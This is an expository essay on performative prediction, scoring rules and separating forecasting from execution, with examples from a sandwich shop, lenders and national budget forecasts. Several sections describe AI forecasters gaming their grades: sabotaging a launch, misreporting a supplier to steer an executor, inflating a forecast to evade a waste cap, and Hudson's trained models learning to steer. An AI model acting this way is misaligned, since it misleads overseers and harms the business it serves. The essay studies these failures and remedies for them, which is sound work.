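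The main difference between the two ideas is that a self-confirming equilibrium requires an agent's plan to be the best one given its beliefs, while performative stability requires only that a model fit the data it produces. A stable forecast need not involve a false belief. The bank's 8 percent forecast is correct, and the bank may know that its interest rates raise defaults. A model can also be stable when a foolish ordering rule uses its forecasts.

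A stable model may not be the best available, even at prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it produces. When the bank forecasts 8 percent, its expected Brier penalty is 0.0736. If the bank forecast zero and priced its loans accordingly, only 4 percent of borrowers would default and the penalty would be 0.04, even though the forecast would be false. This is one way scoring can distort a forecast.

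Prediction error also leaves out profit. The shop's forecast of 10 is both stable and optimal in this sense because its error is zero, the lowest possible. A forecast of zero sandwiches, followed by an order of zero, would be just as accurate.

### Why a second agent can reach the same order

Suppose the shop's owner splits the jobs. A forecaster reads the till each month and reports average sales, and an executor orders that number. The next order is still (10 + 2q)/3, and orders still settle at 10. Telling the forecaster to aim only for accuracy doesn't help, because its sales forecasts are perfect when the order is 10. Nor does running it on a different model that also treats sales as demand. An independent scorer that used the till would also give the forecaster full marks.

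Of the five things a split can separate, the data matter most here. If the owner counts the queue and asks for a forecast of customers instead of sales, the first month exposes the problem, because the forecaster predicts 16.7 customers a day and 20 come. But a combined agent with the same count would detect it just as well.

An owner who hides the executor's orders to keep the forecaster independent can make matters worse. To interpret ten sales, a forecaster needs the number of sandwiches that were on the shelf. If there were 30, ten customers came, but if there were only ten, more may have come. Without the orders, the forecaster can't tell these days apart. An airline's forecaster likewise needs a record of which fares were on sale. Separate data should therefore mean giving the forecaster sources the executor can't alter, while still letting it read the executor's log.

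### Recording and modeling lost sales

The easiest remedy is for the shop to record each day whether it turned any customers away. In *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013) studied how such a record affects regret, the extra cost compared with a seller who knew the demand distribution from the start, when demand comes in whole units. With sales data alone, the worst-case regret keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, and the seller must sometimes order more than seems best in order to learn. With a daily yes-or-no record of lost sales, regret stays below a fixed limit and the need for those extra orders almost disappears.

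In the sandwich shop, the agent can find the best order from the note alone. With an order of 10, the shop turns somebody away two days in three, so the chance that demand is at most 10 is about one third. That is well below the 0.6 that the rule requires, so the agent should order more. With an order of 20, the shop turns somebody away one day in three, so the chance that demand is at most 20 is about two thirds. That is above 0.6, so the agent can stop increasing the order.

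The note must record how many customers were lost, not just that the shelf was empty. When the shop stocks 20, it sells out two days in three, but on half of those days exactly 20 people came and all of them were served. An agent that ordered in tens and counted every empty shelf as a lost sale would raise its order to 30, which costs 3.33 a day.

Besbes and Muharremoglu suggest practical ways to detect lost sales. Shops can put up signs telling customers to ask for missing items, and staff can note when a customer accepts a substitute. Online shops can count clicks on sold-out products. In their numerical tests, detecting even a small share of lost sales removes most of the damage.

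An agent can also make better use of the data it already has by treating sales on a sold-out day as a minimum for demand. If it orders 10 units a day and sells out every day for thirty days, it then records that at least ten customers came each day. It has no evidence that demand is usually 10 or less, so it has a reason to order more.

How much more the shop should order depends on what it assumes about demand that its sales records don't show. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) study sellers with only a fixed sales history and show that the largest past order limits what any method can learn. If the shop always ordered less than the best quantity, it could not identify that quantity even from unlimited days of sales data.

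An agent is better off if it is still placing orders and has a reasonable idea of the shape of demand. In *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2017) study a seller that starts with a range of possible demand distributions and updates its beliefs correctly after every sell-out. Each day it places the order that looks best for that day and never experiments deliberately. They prove that under very general conditions it still ends up at the right order. In the cases they could compute exactly, it usually lost only a fraction of a percent compared with a seller that planned its experiments perfectly. The loss was larger only when the seller was very unsure about the distribution, demand varied little from day to day, and sell-outs were frequent, all at the same time.

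This study and the one finding that a seller must sometimes overstock assume different knowledge, which explains their apparent conflict. A seller that trusts a particular family of demand curves can use sales on slow days to estimate demand on busy ones. The estimates will be bad if the family is wrong, and a seller without one can't make them this way. Both studies support recording lost sales. Besbes and colleagues found that not seeing lost demand always cost much more than skipping experiments, so collecting that data may be more useful than devising a cleverer ordering policy.

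Neither remedy would be enough for the airline, whose forecasts can be wrong even with a complete count of travelers. It needs a model of how travelers choose between fares. Eijken tested a version of the standard method that allows for customers switching to cheaper tickets. In his simulations, this version reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

### Paying for experiments

When better records and better models aren't enough, a business can only learn more by deliberately acting differently and observing the result. A shop that normally orders 20 sandwiches loses an average of 3.33 on a test day when it orders 30, because the ten extra sandwiches cost 20 and bring in an average of 16.67.

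Weekly tests would cost 173 a year. Being stuck at 10 costs 13.33 a day, so a year of tests costs about as much as 13 days of being stuck.

For a shop stuck at ordering 10, a test day of ordering 30 earns 40 on average, ten more than usual. But the agent believes that only ten customers ever come, so it expects to lose 10 on the test day instead of earning 30. By its own estimate, the test costs 40, so an agent that maximizes each day's expected profit will keep ordering 10. An agent that does test shouldn't stop after one slow day, since a third of days are slow. Three test days in a row would all be slow only 1 time in 27.

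Tests can become rarer as evidence accumulates. In Besbes and Muharremoglu's setting, the number of test days needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of days, provided demand doesn't change. If demand does change, the shop should keep testing. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) uses a method that reduces testing automatically as evidence accumulates. Each day the agent picks a demand distribution at random, in proportion to how plausible it is given the data, and orders as if it were true. The orders vary a lot at first and settle down as the agent becomes more certain.

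Lenders can run a hold-out, a group of applicants whom they accept regardless of score. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from the German lender Kreditech, which gave 1,967 customers loans without scoring them. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of normally accepted customers. Kreditech normally accepted about 69 percent of applicants. If the hold-out had the usual mix, the people Kreditech would have rejected defaulted roughly 3.2 times as often as those it would have accepted. The score therefore helped identify riskier applicants, but using it also meant rejecting people who would have repaid. For example, if 10 percent of accepted customers defaulted, about two thirds of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

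Hold-outs cost a lender more than spare sandwiches cost a shop, and borrowers who default bear part of that cost. The fraud study proposes investigating claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, so that the insurer still catches much of the fraud. A lender could similarly reduce the cost by randomly accepting a few applicants just below its threshold and very few far below it. It would have to record each applicant's chance of acceptance to correct for the uneven selection afterward.

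Finding out whether a model does harm requires comparing results with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. A chain of shops could do the same by letting an agent set the orders in a randomly chosen half of its branches.

Small tests can still miss what would happen if everybody changed at once. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other. In the data, refusing appears to leave a country with nothing, while granting a monopoly appears to produce an average benefit of 3.3. Yet if both refused, the investor would still invest and each country's total would be 4. A price test in one branch of a chain has the same weakness if its customers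 walk to another branch.

Splitting the jobs also means deciding who orders the tests. The executor bears the cost of a test day, while the forecaster gets most of the benefit. If the operator grades the executor on this week's profit, the executor will avoid tests, and a forecaster with no power to order can't run them. A combined agent with a long enough horizon would weigh the cost and benefit itself. An operator that splits the jobs should set the test days in advance and leave their cost of 3.33 out of the executor's grade.

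## How scoring a forecaster can distort its actions and its advice

The sandwich agent whose orders fell to 10 a day was only learning from bad data. An agent that tries to score well on its forecasts can cause a different kind of harm if it also has the power to act, because it can bring about outcomes that are easier to predict.

Suppose the shop's agent is about to launch a breakfast range that has a 0.7 chance of hitting its sales target. The owner grades the agent by the Brier rule, a quadratic penalty for probability forecasts. An honest forecast of an event with probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which here is 0.21. But the agent also controls the advertising, and if it cancels the advertisements, the chance of hitting the target falls to 0.05. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.0475. Cancelling the advertisements therefore cuts the agent's expected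 penalty by more than three quarters, even though it ruins a launch that the owner wanted.

The agent forecasts honestly in both cases, so an audit of its honesty would find nothing wrong. But the penalty, p(1 − p), is largest at 0.5 and falls toward zero at both ends, so the agent can reduce it by making the outcome more certain. Raising the chance of success to 0.95 would earn the same penalty as lowering it to 0.05, but making a launch fail is usually easier than making it succeed.

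An agent has the most control over the outcome it forecasts when it forecasts its own behavior. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo et al., 2014) studies an agent that must declare in advance how likely it is to take each action. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best declaration is self-fulfilling, meaning that if the agent later does what is best for itself, its actions match what it declared. Such a declaration might help a supplier plan, but an agent that correctly predicts it will order 20 sandwiches hasn't shown that it knows anything about demand.

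### Giving the forecaster a stake in success

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a scoring rule principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to harm the principal, the person who wants the forecast and pays for it. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs an internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully, and employees could profit by sabotaging the release.

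For a yes-or-no event, the condition is that the agent must never score better if the good outcome doesn't happen than if it does, whatever it has forecast. The Brier rule violates this condition. After the agent forecasts a 0.05 probability that the launch will succeed, its penalty is 0.9025 if the launch succeeds and 0.0025 if it fails.

The owner can fix this with a bonus b for success. After a forecast of r, success then earns b − (1 − r)² and failure earns −r², so the agent does at least as well from success if b is at least 1 − 2r. Since r can be as low as zero, the smallest bonus that always works is 1. With that bonus, the agent's score is

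2r − r² if the launch succeeds, and −r² if it fails.

An honest forecast still gives the agent its best expected score, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. That expected score is now p², which is 0.49 with the advertisements and 0.0025 without them. Any bonus above 0.25 would have saved the advertisements, but the owner would have needed to know in advance what the agent could sabotage and by how much.

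Bonuses are expensive when the forecasters are people. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost roughly n times as much, in the worst case, as one that doesn't guard against sabotage. An ordinary prediction market is cheap because it pays each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, point out that the total payout depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many traders there are. But if any one of ten employees could delay the release, each needs a financial stake in its success.

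The overpayment matters much less when the agents are software, because an operator that grades them in points can give ten of them a bonus as easily as one. The operator still has to decide what counts as success, and an agent might hit the sales target in a way the owner didn't intend, such as by selling at a loss.

*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that the principal in this setting only observes the outcome and pays. In a business that separates forecasting from execution, the executor also reads the forecast and acts on it.

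### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

A forecaster that can't act may still affect the outcome through people who read its forecasts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of a forecast of high inflation that leads people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. In Chan's model, strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world this way. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem.

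Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers look at the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so a forecast of p changes the probability of a run to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is accurate if f(p) equals p, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer either a probable run or an improbable one. But the AI gets its best score, an expected penalty of only 0.054, by forecasting that a run is certain. This forecast raises the probability of a run to 94.6 percent, so it exaggerates a danger that it also creates.

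Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier rule, has this problem. For each rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is accurate but an inaccurate one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier rule, if each percentage point in the forecast moves the true probability by at most 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 10 points. Other scoring rules can make this error as small as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But those rules penalize a mistake near one probability exponentially more than the same mistake near another, so they would be impractical for paying people or training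 models. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. If the model predicts 90 percent, these patients get extra care and only 20 percent of them die, but if it predicts 20 percent, they don't get it and 90 percent die. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70 percent, the highest prediction at which patients don't get extra care.

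The obvious solution is to ask for forecasts conditional on the action. The model can then report 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, and both figures are right whatever the unit decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the action. Conditioning on care might not be enough if, for example, patients read the forecast and lose hope.

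### How an adviser can steer the choice

A forecaster that gives an executor conditional forecasts is an adviser, and it can affect the outcome by influencing the executor's choice. Suppose the shop can buy its bread from supplier A, which delivers on time with probability 0.6, or supplier B, which does so with probability 0.1. The forecaster knows both figures and reports a probability of on-time delivery for each supplier. The executor orders from the supplier with the higher reported probability, so the owner can grade only the forecast for that supplier.

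If the forecaster is honest, the executor chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports zero for A and 0.1 for B, the executor chooses B and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

The lie about supplier A cuts the shop's on-time deliveries from 60 percent to 10 percent, yet the forecaster's record looks excellent. It predicted that 10 percent of supplier B's deliveries would arrive on time, and about 10 percent did. Its figure for A is false, but as long as the executor never orders from A, there are no deliveries to check it against.

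Separating roles, access and scorers would not have prevented this, because the forecaster already can't place orders and the owner already keeps the delivery records. The problem is the forecaster's objective. Even a forecaster whose only objective is accuracy has a stake in the decision whenever the decision determines which of its forecasts the owner can check.

This weakness arises in forecasts about suppliers, prices, loans and advertising, where the action changes the outcome, but not in forecasts of how many customers will join the queue, because the order can't change that number.

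### Rewarding success instead of accuracy alone

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analyzed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Their model has one adviser, two possible outcomes for each action, and an executor who always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. The adviser knows the executor's rule and cares only about its own score.

Under these assumptions, no scoring rule can make complete honesty strictly better than every alternative. As long as the report for B stays below the report for A, changing it affects neither the choice nor the score. At best, a rule can get the owner an honest figure for the chosen action and give the forecaster no reward for lying about the others. According to Hudson, their main negative result is that no symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee even that.

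A scoring rule that favors success can remove the forecaster's incentive to steer the shop to B. The formula used for the breakfast launch, which gives 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure, also works here. Honest reports lead the shop to choose A and give the forecaster an expected score of 0.36, while steering the shop to B gives only 0.01.

The executor then learns which supplier is best and how likely it is to deliver on time, but the figure for B could be anything below 0.6. If A goes out of business, the executor has no reliable information about its second choice. The owner also has to decide what counts as success before the forecaster reports, such as whether to include a late but cheap delivery.

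The formula can fail when several advisers take turns amending a shared forecast and each is paid for the improvement. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the shared forecast correctly gives the first option a probability of 0.8 but gives the second 0.3, when its true probability is 0.75. An adviser who corrects 0.3 to 0.75 earns nothing, because the executor still takes the first option. If the adviser instead raises it to 0.81, the executor takes the second option and the adviser is paid for improving on 0.3. Later advisers who know the truth gain nothing by correcting the exaggeration.

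### Choosing at random some of the time

The false report about A is never tested because the executor never orders from A. Chen and Kash prove that if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the adviser reports, then a scoring rule exists under which the adviser can do best only by being completely honest. Their result covers any number of outcomes.

Suppose the executor orders from the supplier with the higher report nine times in ten and from the other one time in ten. Under the ordinary Brier rule, the lie about A still has a lower expected penalty than honest reports, 0.141 compared with 0.225. To remove the incentive to lie, the owner also has to divide each penalty by the probability with which the executor chose that supplier, so a forecast with a one in ten chance of being tested counts ten times as much when it is tested. The expected penalty is then 0.24 + 0.09 =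 0.33 for honest reports and 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 for the lie.

The forecaster now gives the executor honest figures for both suppliers, including the one the executor will probably reject. To get them, the executor places one order in ten with the worse supplier, which lowers on-time deliveries from 60 to 55 percent. If it did so only once in a hundred orders, on-time deliveries would fall by half a percentage point. But each of those orders would count a hundredfold in the forecaster's grade, so a single delivery could dominate the grade for months.

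Hudson also objects that the amount of data needed to train a model this way grows without limit as the probability of a test shrinks, and that people often can't commit to taking an action that looks terrible, even with a small probability. A shop might accept a late bread delivery for the sake of a test, but a hospital shouldn't withhold treatment for one.

Experiments that a business already runs to collect data can also help keep its forecaster honest, if they are chosen at random with probabilities the owner knows.

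Having the executor choose at random doesn't always keep a shared forecast accurate either. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the shared forecast correctly gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the executor chooses each option in proportion to its reported probability. Under the scoring rule Chen and Kash pair with this method, the next adviser does best by changing both figures to 0.75, so the executor can no longer tell the options apart.

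### Paying the adviser from the result

A business that won't make bad choices on purpose can let the adviser recommend an action. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, assumes that the executor always follows the recommendation. It finds that, besides the recommendation and facts that the action can't affect, the adviser can be induced to reveal only the recommended action's expected value.

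Suppose supplier A would bring the shop a profit of 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, and supplier B would always bring 19. A is better on average, but B is more attractive to an adviser that earns points for predicting the exact profit, because B's profit is certain. Rewarding the adviser for predicting any detail beyond the average creates this kind of bias. The executor therefore can't, in general, give the adviser a strict incentive to report how risky the recommended action is.

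Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. Suppose a share in the delivery example pays 1 if the bread arrives on time. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, by 0.5 per share bought. An adviser that recommends A keeps buying until the price reaches 0.6, a share's expected value. It pays a total of 0.36 for 1.2 shares and expects 0.72 back. An adviser that recommends B stops at 0.2 shares and expects a profit of only 0.01.

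The purchase reveals the adviser's estimate, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the better supplier. The expected profit of 0.36 equals the score under Othman and Sandholm's rule because the two schemes are mathematically identical.

The drawback of this remedy is that it gives the adviser the executor's objective. The operator can still separate the two agents' roles, data and models, but it no longer has one agent whose objective is accuracy and another whose objective is money. The remedy also requires that no adviser can profit from the project's failure. In a company, this rules out short-selling (betting that the company's shares will fall). An adviser that expects every option to fail can decline to buy shares, but it can't earn anything by being right.

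An adviser may also have an outside interest in the decision, such as a commission from B. Under the share scheme, steering the shop to B costs the forecaster 0.35, so any larger commission would make lying profitable. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules that keep forecasts truthful even when experts have such interests.

### Making two forecasters compete

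Paying the adviser based on the result requires the operator to put a value on every outcome, and choosing at random requires the operator to make some bad decisions. Hudson shows that adding a second forecaster can avoid both problems. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, so the two scores add to zero. A supplier that is easy to predict makes both forecasters more accurate, so neither gains an advantage.

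Suppose both forecasters report zero for A and 0.1 for B. The executor orders from B and both score zero. Either forecaster could do better by honestly reporting 0.6 for A. The executor uses the more favorable of the two reports on each supplier, so it would switch to A. The honest forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.24 and its rival's 0.60. The honest one would gain 0.36, so the shared false report can't last.

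Hudson's theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Under that assumption, the executor takes its preferred action and receives honest forecasts about it in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports from which no forecaster gains by departing alone. Those forecasts cover the full range of outcomes, while Oesterheld and Conitzer's single adviser has no strict reason to reveal that much. The operator doesn't have to tell the forecasters what it values or build those values into the score. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule achieves this, so an operator is unlikely to find a rule that works by accident.

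Forecasters gain nothing by lying about rejected actions, and a rival can exploit a large enough lie. If the executor chooses at random among a few acceptable actions, it can get honest forecasts for all of them without ever trying a terrible one.

The assumption of equal knowledge is important because, without it, a forecaster can gain by misleading the shop into choosing the worse supplier. Suppose both forecasters know that A's probability is 0.6, but only the first knows that B's is 0.5. The second believes B's is 0.1. If the first reports 0.5 for B, the executor chooses A and the scores are tied. If it reports 0.61, the executor chooses B, and the first forecaster beats its rival by 0.148 on average.

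Hudson is less concerned about unequal information when both forecasts come from the same model. Two copies given the same data should have the same information, which makes them suitable competitors. However, they are also likely to make the same mistakes, and neither would gain by correcting an error it can't detect.

Options must also be specific. If the choice is only "order from A", the forecasts may still influence how much the executor orders or for which day. Including these details multiplies the options, but Hudson shows that the executor can search them by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

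### Removing unpredictability from the score

Boeken and colleagues prove that no scoring rule that uses only the outcome and the forecast for the chosen action can solve the problem for every possible executor. An executor could respond to every roughly honest report with an action that is hard to predict, and to certain false reports with one that is easy to predict. A forecaster facing it would score better by lying. The theorem covers executors whether or not they choose at random. It does not apply to Chen and Kash's method, because their scores also depend on the probability of each choice.

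Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to score the forecaster mainly on the result and add a small bonus for accuracy. In the earlier example, supplier A brings an average profit of 20 and supplier B always brings 19. On a quadratic score that runs from zero to one, an honest forecast earns two thirds of the accuracy bonus for A and all of it for B. If the maximum bonus is 0.9, A is worth 20.6 to the adviser and B is worth 19.9, so the adviser recommends A and still has a reason to forecast A's profits accurately. If the maximum bonus is 5, A is worth 23.3 and B is worth 24, so the adviser recommends the wrong supplier.

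This gives the executor a full forecast for the chosen action, which Oesterheld and Conitzer showed is impossible in general. It works here because the operator also knows a minimum difference in value between any two options and keeps the accuracy bonus below it. An operator may well know that minimum for a safe option and a bold one, but probably not for twenty similar suppliers.

The second method removes the part of the penalty that the forecaster can't avoid by forecasting well. The expected Brier penalty is (p − r)² + p(1 − p), and the second term measures only how unpredictable the outcome is. If the owner grades the forecaster on (p − r)² alone, an honest forecast gets zero whatever the action, so neither canceling advertisements nor steering the shop to B improves the score. The owner doesn't know p but can estimate the squared error from repeated outcomes. If a share s of n deliveries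 arrives on time, the estimate is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

For example, if the forecast is 0.6 and seven of ten deliveries arrive on time, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.0233, or about −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many batches approaches the true squared error.

This method needs at least two outcomes for the same action, so it can't grade a one-off decision. It also removes the reward for steering the executor without adding a penalty. A forecaster that misleads the executor about A and is honest about B scores zero, the same as one that is honest about both.

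The table compares the forecaster's expected score for honest reports with its score for falsely reporting zero for A. Higher scores are better.

| Scoring method | Honest | False report for A | What the executor can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty for the chosen supplier | −0.24 | −0.09 | Not the choice of supplier |
| Success bonus, or shares | 0.36 | 0.01 | The best supplier and its expected value |
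| Random choice with adjusted penalties | −0.33 | −0.69 | The figures for every supplier |
| Competition with an honest rival | 0 | −0.36 | The best supplier and a full forecast for it |
| Squared error only | 0 | 0 | The figure for the chosen supplier |

### Evidence from trained systems

These theorems are about forecasters that always choose the best-scoring report. There is little evidence that trained AI systems behave this way. Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision maker. A randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities, and Hudson trained other models to predict them. Training accounted for how each prediction would affect the decision, so it directly rewarded predictions that steered the decision maker well.

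Without a safeguard, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action, and the less it was trained to correct that forecast.

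Models trained to compete didn't develop this behavior, and the decision maker's results kept improving. Both findings held when Hudson made the two competing forecasts slightly different, which offers some reassurance about the assumption of equal knowledge. They also held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of competitors.

The experiment shows that steering can emerge when training rewards it. It provides much less evidence about whether a language model working as a shop's forecaster would steer, because Hudson built the incentive into the training. Hudson names more complex environments, especially ones with real data, as the next step.

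### Models trained only on past data

A common reply is that ordinary forecasting models have no incentive to influence the outcomes they predict. A model fitted to last year's deliveries, for example, is trained only to match outcomes that its forecasts couldn't have changed.

Theory partly supports this reply. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining settles at an accurate forecast, as it did for the bank whose interest rates raised defaults. Oesterheld and colleagues add that such training doesn't favor one accurate forecast over another. But chance may decide which one the model reaches. In the bank-run example, the forecast settles at 10 percent if it starts below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it starts above. The model's honest forecasts may therefore sustain a run even if it isn't trying to cause one.

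Hudson lists several ways the reply can fail. A model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, because its developers designed it to or because it learned to. A language-model agent that reads its grading rule and reasons about what to report could do this even if nobody trained it on the results of its own forecasts. A model trained on historical data may also behave differently once it can influence outcomes. And future developers may build powerful models by methods other than the gradual adjustments the reply depends on.

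Training on past data may also be a weak fix for a model that has already learned to steer. In a second experiment, Hudson started with such models and stopped their predictions from affecting the decision, which is equivalent to training on past data. Steering decreased, but it fell faster and further when two slightly different forecasts from the same model competed.

The failure a business could most easily cause by itself comes from selecting forecasters by their scores. Suppose a chain has ten branches, each with its own forecaster trained only on past data. By accident, one forecaster badly underrates supplier A, so its branch orders from B, whose deliveries are easier to predict. After 50 deliveries to each branch, that forecaster will almost certainly have the best record, with an average penalty of about 0.09 against 0.24 for the others. If the chain then copies it to every branch,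 all ten will order from B, although no forecaster tried to influence anything. The chain could avoid this by having all ten forecast the same deliveries, so that the faulty forecaster no longer benefits from an easier supplier.

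## Evidence from governments, companies and banks that separated the roles

Hudson's experiments used a toy environment. The longest record of separating the roles in practice comes from human institutions. Some of them gave forecasting or approval to people who don't carry out the decision.

National budgets supply the most data. A finance ministry predicts growth and tax receipts, and its government decides how much to tax and spend, so the government is a combined agent. It also has a stake in the forecast, because a high revenue forecast lets ministers put off unpopular cuts. In 2001, for example, the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

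### Official forecasts in 33 countries

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) tested whether such cases are typical by comparing official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, the governments' forecasts were too optimistic, especially those that looked further ahead.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Growth too optimistic by (percentage points) |
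|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance was about half a percent of GDP worse than expected. Optimism about growth could therefore explain nearly all of the error in budget forecasts one year ahead and more than half of it three years ahead.

The errors varied widely between countries. US and UK forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP. That was about the size of those countries' average deficits, so both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa tended to be too pessimistic about their budgets. Optimism was greater in both booms and slumps, because forecasters expected booms to last and slumps to pass quickly.

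This evidence doesn't prove that governments deliberately biased their forecasts. Forecasters can easily make the honest mistake of extrapolating a boom, and some official forecasts may really be targets. A better test compares forecasters who predict the same thing but have different stakes in it, and Frankel cites two such comparisons. The White House budget office predicted growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the independent Congressional Budget Office or the Federal Reserve. Japan's official growth forecasts, made 16 months ahead, were 0.7 percentage points too high and significantly less accurate than private ones. Uncertainty about the economy can't explain these gaps, because every forecaster faced it, though differences in skill and methods may also have contributed.

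### How deficit limits affected the forecasts

The Stability and Growth Pact requires euro area members to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Frankel found that countries bound by this rule made more optimistic forecasts than other countries, mainly in booms. Governments under the rule were meeting the limit by changing their forecasts when they should have changed their policies. For each percent by which GDP exceeded its trend, their budget forecasts two years ahead became about half a percent of GDP more optimistic.

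*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that euro governments already over the deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP made the most optimistic forecasts. When forecasting the following year, they overestimated their budget balances by 1.7 percent of GDP more than European countries outside the euro with deficits above 3 percent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro members only once forecast a deficit above the limit two years ahead, although actual deficits exceeded it much more often.

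A business could make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose the sandwich shop's owner forbids any order that the agent expects to waste more than five sandwiches a day. An order of 20 wastes 3.33 on average and an order of 30 wastes 10, so the rule should block the larger order. But if the agent wants to order 30, perhaps because the supplier rewards volume, it can get around the rule by forecasting average demand of 25 instead of 20. A cap on the order itself, like the ones that regulators impose on trading algorithms, doesn't depend on the agent's forecast.

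Limits can also make forecasts too pessimistic. *Germany's even larger than expected fiscal surpluses* reports that German revenues and surpluses have been systematically higher than forecast since 2011, after the country wrote a "debt brake" into its constitution. The bias was absent from 1999 to 2008, and the German government's forecasts missed by more than the International Monetary Fund's. The direction of the bias may depend on whether a government gets into trouble for forecasting a deficit or for running one. In the first case it will forecast too small a deficit, while in the second a pessimistic forecast gives it a safety margin.

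### Chile's expert panels

In 2000, Chile adopted a budget rule that depends on two estimates: how far the economy is from its long-run trend, and the medium-term price of copper, the country's main export. Two panels of experts make these estimates. The government may exceed its deficit target only if output or the copper price is below trend, and it must save the extra revenue when they are above trend.

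Suppose copper sells for $4 a pound and the panel puts the long-run price at $3. The government must save the revenue from the extra dollar. A finance minister who set the long-run price could call $4 the new normal and spend the money. That would have been tempting in 2008, when copper peaked and the government's refusal to spend the proceeds pushed its poll ratings very low. When the global recession arrived a year later, the government spent its savings, and the president and finance minister became the most popular officials since the return of democracy.

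Chile's forecasts lacked the usual optimistic bias. One year ahead, they were too low by 0.8 points for growth and by 1.4 percent of GDP for the budget balance. Frankel credits the panels for this and recommends that other countries copy them.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The averages cover 1977 to 2009, but the panels began work only in 2000, so more than two thirds of the period came before them. The absence of optimism during the boom of 2003 to 2008 is more relevant, but that is one boom in one country, and its leaders also deserve some of the credit. The reform introduced the panels and the budget rule together, so nobody can separate their effects.

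For an AI system, the most useful feature of Chile's design is that it separated only a small part of the work. The panels supply just the two numbers that a government would be most tempted to adjust, and elected politicians decide the rest of the budget. A shop could likewise let its agent do everything except estimate how many customers the shop turned away.

### Independent forecasters in the euro area

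Frankel and Schreger compared more countries to test whether governments made less biased forecasts when an independent national body published its own forecast of the budget balance. Among euro members already over the 3 percent limit, governments in countries with such a body made forecasts that were less optimistic by 2.7 percent of GDP one year ahead and 2.8 percent two years ahead.

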